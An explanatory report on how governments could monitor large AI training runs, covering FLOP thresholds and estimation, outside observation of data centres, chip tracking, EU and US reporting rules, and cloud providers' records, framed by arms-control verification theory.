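# Unobtrusive monitoring of large AI training runs: what is feasible and how much access it takes

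## What a government would check, and what makes a check intrusive

Monitoring an AI training run means that an outsider checks whether and how a company is using large numbers of computer chips to create an AI model. Governments have two main reasons to want such checks. First, some laws attach duties to the largest models, so regulators have to find out who is building one. Second, rival states might someday agree to limit what they build, and each would want evidence that the other was complying. The possible methods range from satellite photographs to devices wired into a data centre's network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field led from the research organisation RAND, concluded that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

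Here, "operator" means the company or state whose computing is being monitored, and "verifier" means the government or international body monitoring it.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those weights. It starts with weights that produce gibberish and works through an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next.

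Operators train large models on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A single chip would need more than a human lifetime to finish, so the operator divides the work among many thousands of chips running in step. Each group of chips runs its own slice of the data through the model, compares the predictions with the right answers, and calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. The groups then combine their corrections over the network and all apply the same change, so they start the next cycle with identical weights. No group can continue until the corrections are combined, so one slow chip delays all the others. Each cycle takes seconds, and a large run repeats it hundreds of thousands of times over weeks or months.

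Unlike training, inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, leaves the weights fixed. Each user's request goes to one small group of chips, which answers it without waiting for the other groups in the building, and the load rises and falls with the number of people using the model. Anyone trying to tell the two apart without reading the code relies on training's regular alternation between computing and synchronising, its heavy traffic among all the chips at once, and its weeks of steady work. However, the same chips do both jobs, and the distinction is not always clear because some training methods have the model generate a great deal of output and then train on it.

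### How large the largest runs are

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run triggers legal duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has one at 10^25 FLOP.

The largest publicly known runs are now around a hundred times that figure. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times piece in Italian translation, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 operations, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 1.8 × 10^19 for the first GPT model in 2018. These are estimates, because the big companies do not publish their training details. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI lists a smaller run, xAI's Grok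 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known. It also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, shows how an outsider can informally estimate the compute used to train Anthropic's Mythos model. It assumes a power supply of 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, for a combined peak of 4 × 10^20. Three months at 40% of that peak comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Every input is a guess, and the result could easily be off by a factor of two, but that matters little to a regulator whose threshold is a hundred times lower.

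The number of chips used in training has grown along with the amount of computation. Leaked data suggest that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

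At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run becomes 25 times larger in two years, so a fixed FLOP threshold soon catches ordinary runs as well as exceptional ones. The FLOP count also depends on which computing it includes. Researchers often use "training compute" to mean only the final run that produces the finished model, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* does, but the experiments beforehand can also use substantial compute. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but more over its whole development.

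### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues, adapting a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, split the question of whether a company is obeying the rules on large training runs into four questions. Identifying which of the four a monitoring method addresses clears up most of the confusion about what the method can achieve. All four depend on the idea of declared work, which is the computing that the operator has told the verifier about.

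A developer reports that it trained a model on certain data and code, using a certain number of FLOP, and the verifier checks whether the report is accurate. A tax inspector does much the same at a brewery when checking whether a ledger entry for a thousand litres of a certain ale is true.

A developer's declaration can be accurate and still describe a use that breaks the rules, so the verifier also has to check that the declared uses comply. Baker and colleagues give the example of a verifier that wants to confirm a developer's reported results from testing whether a large model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

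A data centre could declare its large customers and what they ran, but leave one out. Checking that declared clusters do nothing undeclared is called compute accounting, and it has become harder as sites have grown. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of the time could complete more than twenty runs of that size every month. A run of GPT-4's size, which is about twice the EU's threshold, would therefore use less than a twentieth of this publicly known site's monthly capacity.

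Last, a state lists the large AI data centres on its territory, and the verifier checks that no undeclared clusters exist there.

A determined violator will try to evade whichever of these four checks is weakest. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching the violator is therefore the chance that the weakest check succeeds, however good the other three are. For example, a method that proves what happened in every declared run gives no protection against a hidden building full of chips. They add that this simple rule doesn't account for how small violations spread over several checks can add up.

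These checks would apply only to large operations. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as using thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they note that a regime could set the threshold higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips. Exempting smaller users keeps the monitoring away from university clusters and home computers. It also leaves a gap, because a dangerous model, once trained, may not need a large data centre to do harm.

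### Four kinds of burden

Intrusiveness is the burden that monitoring places on the operator. Separating it into four burdens is more useful than treating it as one quantity, because a method can be light on one and heavy on another. People often use a single scale, with satellites at the low end and resident inspectors at the high end.

An operator will first ask whether the monitoring slows the work or forces changes to it. Even a small slowdown is expensive. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost about $35 billion. A check that slowed it by one per cent would waste the equivalent of 7,000 chips, or $350 million of the data centre's cost. Some methods barely slow the work but require the operator to change how it works, for example by keeping records it would otherwise discard or by running its calculations so that someone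 else can reproduce them exactly. Monitoring that only observes, without altering or slowing the work, is called passive.

A check can also be intrusive because it exposes secrets. The weights of a leading model are the product of the whole investment, and they fit on a few storage devices. Anyone who copies them has the model. The training code and data are valuable too, and a data centre that rents out its chips holds the private information of customers who never agreed to an inspection.

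Physical access means people or equipment inside the building. Even a harmless instrument needs someone to install it and someone to check it for tampering, and every visitor or foreign device is a problem for the operator's security staff.

Finally, a method may give the verifier some control. Baker and colleagues discuss chips locked so that they will not run work that breaks the rules. The lock verifies compliance by making violation impossible, but it also gives whoever holds the keys control over someone else's industry. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that control, and they warn more generally that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power.

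A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data crossing a cable. A tap that only copies need not slow training, and it gives the verifier no way to stop anything. But the cables between chips in a training run carry corrections to the weights, sometimes the weights themselves, and often the training data, so an unprotected tap is among the worst methods for protecting secrets. The proposed remedy is to analyse the copied traffic inside a sealed device that both sides have examined and that passes on only its conclusion. Whether the tap is tolerable then depends on whether both sides trust the sealed device.

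### Why good monitoring can wreck an agreement

The tap is an example of a problem that political scientists have studied in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money if both held back. The common answer is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this answer incomplete, because a state that wants to be believed can allow enough access for any cheating to be detected at once. A full answer must also explain why states refuse that access.

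Their explanation is that inspection reveals more than whether the inspected side is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. A workable agreement must show enough to reassure the monitoring side without showing so much that it endangers the inspected side.

They put this into a model with two states. State B could arm in secret, and state A watches. Each round of arming costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everybody knows. If it has not yet succeeded, A notices the attempt with probability τ. Let S be what the two states together save through an agreement, G what B would gain from being newly armed compared with being caught, and δ a discount for the future. B will not cheat in secret if

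δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward that B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. In an invented example that ignores the discount, S is 10, k is 1 and λ is 0.2. If success would gain B 20, the agreement holds as long as A notices at least one in eight unfinished attempts. If success would gain B 40, A has to notice at least five in eight. A has to watch more closely when the prize is greater or the cheating is quicker, and this sets a minimum for τ.

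Sometimes A can reach the floor with its own satellites and spies, so an agreement needs no cooperation from B. Otherwise B has to open up, which raises τ but may also improve A's prospects in a fight or an arms race. Past a certain degree of openness, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. B foresees this and will not open up beyond that point, which is the ceiling. An agreement is possible only where the floor lies below the ceiling, and Coe and Vaynman trace failures to meet this condition in Iraq after 1991, between the world wars and during the Cold War.

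The argument is weaker than its pessimistic title suggests, because it depends on monitoring revealing more than compliance. If monitoring revealed only compliance, the two sides in the model would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. The trade-off therefore limits agreement when three conditions hold together: A cannot see enough from outside, the access it needs would expose other things of value, and A cannot credibly promise to leave those things alone.

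How intrusive a check must be depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Turning the material into weapons is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many military bases, so a verifier would have to inspect far more places and would see far more secrets.

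A large training run resembles both in some ways. Like the production plant, it needs a huge building and months of work. But the same chips are also used to answer customers' questions, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this kind of overlap creates for any technology with civilian and military applications, since states do not want to limit the valuable civilian uses. The secrets are also stored on the machines that the verifier wants to examine. AI is worse than the older cases in one respect, because a copy of the weights is the capability itself, whereas an inspector who studies a missile does not leave with the missile.

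Technology could ease the trade-off in two ways. Better observation from outside would raise τ without giving inspectors access to the data centre. An instrument inside the data centre would have to raise the chance of detection while revealing almost nothing else. Ideally, it would report only yes or no, with the operator sure that it could not leak other information and the verifier sure that its answer could not be falsified. These requirements are hard to meet, and much of the technical work on AI verification is an attempt to meet them.

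In the model, A never accuses an innocent B, but real detectors have a false-alarm rate, the share of compliant cases they wrongly flag. The model also treats monitoring as free, which is reasonable when it costs a few inspectors' salaries but much less so when a check slows a $35 billion site. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals have to be open to a bargain in principle before it matters whether anyone could verify it.

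### At home and between rivals

Coe and Vaynman wrote about states that might go to war. A government can monitor its own companies much more easily. It can demand records by law, fine a company that lies and prosecute the people responsible. The company is also unlikely to control the electricity grid or the factory that made its chips. It still has secrets to protect, mostly from competitors, and may reasonably fear that officials will leak them or use them for some other purpose. But courts and statutes can bind a government to limits on how it uses the information, while rival states find it hard to promise each other such limits. More openness is therefore acceptable in domestic monitoring than between rival states.

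Between rival states, the operator may have its government's support, including intelligence services, control over the staff and the means to alter equipment before any verifier sees it. Baker and colleagues therefore look for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. Each side also has reason to distrust the other's equipment, since a meter made in the verifier's country might be a listening device and one made in the operator's country might be built to give false readings. The verifier cannot compel cooperation, but a refusal can count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that a state which will not cooperate has something to hide.

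Some cases, such as chip exports, fall between domestic regulation and arms control. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to many countries, and Baker and colleagues argue that a reliable way to verify how buyers use the chips could replace some of the blanket bans. Unlike an arms-control inspector, the seller can withhold the next shipment, but the chips are in another country. A method that would satisfy a regulator at home, such as a signed report with a penalty for lying, may be of very little use there.

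## What can be seen without entering a data centre

Several monitoring methods require no cooperation from the operator. A government can buy satellite photographs, read building permits, study electricity and customs records, and use its intelligence services, all without slowing the chips or seeing anyone's code. These methods are much better at checking the size of a known site than at finding an undeclared one, and they cannot determine what the chips inside are doing.

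### Buildings and cooling equipment

An AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the surrounding ground. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its public database of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling units topped with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

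The search normally starts with a lead rather than with the images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts looked there for freshly cleared land and found buildings they recognised from an Amazon site in Indiana. Many other leads come from paperwork. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need a permit for them, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding 312 pages of permit documents on OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center.

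Epoch AI now lists 96 sites, with room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. It estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily secret, because Epoch concentrates on the biggest sites, most of them in the United States, and has not yet worked through the many smaller ones.

Photographs are most useful when there is a claim to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tracks a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still only nearing completion in August. Photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the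 permits covered 15.

According to the same study, ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The buildings can look too generic, the power station may be elsewhere, and in hot countries the substation may be indoors. Recent sharp images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so scanning a whole country is expensive for anyone without satellites of their own. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

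A confirmed data centre may not be used for AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to show whether it is. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) tried to infer this with a statistical model trained on what companies disclose about their sites' infrastructure. Confirmed AI sites were more common among those the model picked out, but the paper presents the model as a way to narrow the search, not as a test of whether a given site is used for AI.

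### From cooling towers to FLOP

Cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of computing power, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch counts the cooling units, estimates each one's capacity from its type and the number and size of its fans, and uses the total to estimate the power of the computing equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

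Epoch expects its estimate of a data centre's computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook a Microsoft site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how far the method can go in a country where a foreign verifier has no access. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of its computing equipment at 170 megawatts as of August 2026. Suppose first that the site used chips like Nvidia's H100, rated at 700 watts each. Servers, networking and other equipment use power too, so Epoch's general allowance is 1.74 watts of computing equipment for every watt of chip:

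170,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.74) ≈ 140,000 chips

An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch believes most frontier training uses. A 30-day month has 2.6 million seconds, so the most that the site could do is:

140,000 × (2 × 10^15) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP per month

But Horinger almost certainly doesn't use H100s. Epoch thinks it uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which do less work per watt, and estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That lowers the monthly maximum to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A cautious verifier might instead assume that Huawei had secretly obtained the best chips available. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, gets the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s from 946 megawatts. At that ratio, Horinger could reach 10^27 FLOP a month. The assumption about chips therefore affects the estimate more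 here than the usual error in reading the cooling equipment.

These figures assume that every chip runs at its peak all month. At 40% of peak, the share assumed in the earlier estimate for Anthropic's Mythos, Horinger's Huawei chips would still pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under two days. Because the figures are upper limits, they are more useful for ruling out runs above a higher threshold. If Epoch is right about the chips, Horinger alone would need at least about ten weeks to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, even at peak.

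### Heat, exhaust and electricity

A finished building may stand empty for months, so a verifier also wants to know when the machines start. At Horinger, Epoch looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning, and for water vapour above the towers. Thermal cameras are a more direct check. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* reports a drone survey in March 2026 of a 50-megawatt building that had been due to open five months earlier. The cooling equipment was in place, but the building was not operating.

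Satellites can take similar pictures without entering anyone's airspace. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, published an image of a large bitcoin mine in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu says the image shows which chillers and transformers are active. This claim comes from the seller and concerns a single image. Heat alone also doesn't show that a site is doing AI work, since a bitcoin mine gives off plenty of it too.

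Where a data centre generates its own power from gas, the exhaust may be visible from space. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used a NASA satellite to measure pollution from the power plant that serves Colossus 2. The study averaged hourly readings over two weeks, rotating them to align the wind directions, and subtracted the pollution that Memphis produced before the plant opened. The plume first appeared in December 2025. After February 2026 it averaged 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the rate implied by the permit for the plant's permanent turbines.

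The method worked because the plant emitted so much pollution. Gauld and colleagues say that they could not have detected the plant if its emissions had been at the permitted level, even though it served a site drawing nearly a gigawatt. So failing to detect a plume is no evidence that a site is idle, and sites that use the grid have no such plume.

For those sites, a verifier can look at electricity records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating a site's FLOP from its energy use, but says that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 bitcoin mines that the US government has identified. To get these records, a verifier also needs the utility's help or a spy inside it, and the utility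 knows little about a site with its own power plant. A power meter installed on site would show much more, but it requires the operator's consent.

All these methods can find buildings, and sometimes busy chips, but they reveal almost nothing about whether the chips are training a model. The cooling towers would look much the same whether a site spent the month training or answering customers' questions. Intercepting communications from outside doesn't help much, because the heavy traffic typical of a training run stays on the building's internal network. Epoch often cannot even establish which AI company is renting a site.

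### How large a hidden site could be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect sites that nobody is trying to hide to be mostly detectable from outside down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, often an array of towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so such a site would stand out.

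The cooling of a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a data centre with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Including smaller data centres also means checking more places, since the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They give no false-alarm rate. A national search would need one, because a classifier that wrongly flagged even one ordinary building in a thousand would produce too many suspected sites to check.

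They are also less confident about deliberately hidden sites. They cannot rule out concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They do not estimate the probability of finding such a site. The older literature also offers little guidance. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues said only that outside methods could plausibly detect large-scale AI infrastructure, and warned that an adversary might disguise it or spread it over several smaller sites.

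How much this uncertainty matters depends on the threshold. At 40% of peak, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days, but would need four years to reach 10^27 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest known runs. A site with 100,000 could reach 10^27 FLOP in five months. Outside observation therefore gives reasonable protection against a secret attempt to match the leading models from a single site, but very little against a secret run just over the EU's threshold.

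Ordinary intelligence work can fill some of the gap, because a large project involves many people before there is anything to photograph. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt that may not begin even partial operations until late 2027, but which the press has already learned about from people familiar with the project. Insiders who come forward could help for the same reason. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records may point to an undeclared site. Seismic and acoustic sensors can help confirm suspicions about an underground site, but they have to be near it, so they are little use for searching a country.

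### Following the chips instead

A verifier can also track chips from the factory, because almost all advanced AI chips pass through a handful of companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would register each new chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and ban its transfer to anywhere else.

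Registering chips has a great advantage over searching for buildings because it starts from a known total. If a factory makes a million chips and inspectors can account for only 950,000, they know that 50,000 are missing, whether those chips are in one large hall or a thousand containers. Registration requires more cooperation than satellite imaging does, but mainly from chipmakers and exporters, and it need not expose any developer's code or weights.

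Customs and bank records are a weaker version of the same idea. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips far above what a region's declared data centres need, and requiring banks to flag unusually large purchases. These records already exist, but they miss smuggled chips and chips that never cross a border. A registry records where a chip was delivered, but someone must still check that it stays there. Location checks built into chips might help, if the operator could not falsify them.

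A state that makes its own chips could stay outside the registry. China is the obvious case, but its chipmakers depend on scarce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Monitoring memory as well as finished chips would therefore help limit the hidden production a verifier had to worry about. Even so, 11% of Nvidia's output would be enough for several sites the size of Horinger.

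The chips already in the world are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data, count 20.2 million, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. This is their rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which is not very reassuring because a million H100s would nearly equal Colossus 2. The missing chips probably have many owners, most of whom are not hiding anything.

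A registry started tomorrow would miss these chips, so their owners would have to declare them, and outside searches would be needed to catch owners who did not. Older chips do matter less as the largest sites grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so an agreement meant to prevent dangerous abilities may have to lower its threshold over time. A stock of chips too small to matter today could then be enough for a violation.

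## Reports and records from developers and cloud providers

Outside observation cannot show what the chips are computing, so a government that wants to know about a training run usually has to ask the developer or the cloud company that rented out the chips. The developer knows exactly what it ran, and the cloud company knows roughly how much computing each customer used. Answering barely slows the training, because most of the information already exists. But the government has to rely on answers from the company under scrutiny, or from one that earns money from it.

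### Counting the operations

Legal thresholds are in FLOP, which developers normally have to calculate because they have no meter that counts it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission intends to apply the EU's AI Act, describe two ways to do this.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by their utilisation (the average share of that peak that they achieve) and by the length of the run in seconds:

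FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The other method ignores the chips and starts from the model. It needs the number of parameters, which for this purpose are the model's weights, and the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads during training:

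FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

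These two calculations agree to within 4% and could describe the same run. Real records can differ by much more, often for innocent reasons.

One reason is the choice of peak speed. Nvidia's H100, for example, does twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The European Commission counts operations equally whatever their precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic but used the 16-bit peak in the formula, with the same utilisation, would report half the true figure.

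Chips also do work that the model-based formula leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole prediction step adds two operations to the formula's six, so a count of the operations the chips performed can be a third higher than the formula's result. The Commission allows developers to leave out these repeated operations.

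The model-based formula can also give too high a figure. Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates the computation tenfold. The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

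The gap can be even larger when a model generates its own training material. Suppose it generates 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Generating takes two operations per weight for each token and training takes six, so generating the answers takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60. A developer that applied the formula only to those ten answers would count 60 of the 260 units, less than a quarter. The Commission wants developers to count all 260, including the computation used for discarded answers, unless the generated data is publicly accessible.

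A verifier benefits from asking for both calculations. One uses chip records and the other uses the size of the model and its training data, so an unexplained gap between them is a good reason to ask questions. But if the developer supplied every number, agreement between the two is only weak evidence that they are correct.

### What the laws require

The EU has the most detailed rules on counting training compute. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. A regulator can therefore, in principle, learn about a large run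 before it begins.

The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the FLOP count, but it has to supply the evidence. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and impose a fine.

The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough to establish that a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it exceeds thirtyfold. But it is far too imprecise to verify that a declared cluster did no undeclared work, because 30% of that run is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for nine more runs at the threshold.

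The estimate also leaves out a good deal of a developer's computing. Providers need not count safety tests, exploratory research, or failed attempts to generate training data. Nor do they have to count the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach the new one. These exclusions are mostly sensible if the aim is to judge one finished model, but they mean that an honest notice can describe only a small part of what a data centre did. (Whether FLOP still tracks what a model can do is a separate problem.)

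The Act's duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. This leaves another gap, because a developer that trained a very large model only for its own use, with no plan to sell it in Europe, might never have to notify anyone.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

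American state laws set a higher threshold and require less information about training. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law does not require developers to announce a training run or disclose how many operations it used. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has the same threshold and also focuses on safety plans and incidents. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

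A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the government has created one in practice. Either way, access shortly before release comes too late to monitor a training run, because most of the computing is over by then.

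A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is more relevant to cloud companies. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To tell whether it needs a licence, an operator has to know who its customers are and how much computing they use. A verifier would want the same information first.

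The United States once had a rule much closer to direct monitoring of training. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports of clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations a second and fast enough internal networks. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of monitoring methods, Ansari (2026) treats the order as evidence that governments can administer this kind of reporting, but adds that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company tried to evade the rule.

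All these rules have the same weakness. Ansari compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that all three relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to confirm that a figure was right or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider holds a second set of records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using cloud companies as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as governments already require banks to identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments.

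Cloud companies already hold much of the information needed to monitor training runs, because they use it to bill customers and keep their machines running. They know who pays, which chips the customer has, how those chips are connected and how many hours the customer uses them. They can often see power draw and the volume of network traffic too. Heim and colleagues argue that this is probably enough to estimate how much computing a customer has used and to judge whether the work is large-scale training or inference, without looking at the customer's code or data.

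Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which the cloud company would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run) and automatically issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. In the example above, a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that peak, does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A warning at half the threshold would come after about 3.5 million.

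But the cloud company does not know exactly how efficiently the customer uses the chips. H100s running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic would need only 1.4 million chip-hours. A warning set at that cautious level would go off after six days for any customer keeping 10,000 chips busy, even one that was only answering users' questions. The running total works well as a reason to look more closely, but on its own it would produce many false alarms.

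Power, network and utilisation data could help the cloud company distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They achieved this under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their workloads.

A cloud company cannot tell from its records what kind of data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. It would need access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even from the owner of the machine, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

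Each cloud company also sees only its own machines. A customer could stay below the warning level at each of several companies and exceed it in total without being noticed, unless the companies or a regulator combined their records. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied the wider problem of customers who split up or alter their work to avoid regulation. They are fairly optimistic that this can be detected, but their method relies on assumptions about what cloud companies can see. Pooling records would be harder across borders than within one country, and Heim and colleagues warn that developers might move to places with weaker oversight.

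The most serious limitation is that many of the largest developers, such as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, have their own data centres and do not need an outside cloud company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, so that none could avoid them by calling the work internal. This would ensure that the records exist, but they would not be independent, because the company keeping them would also be training the model.

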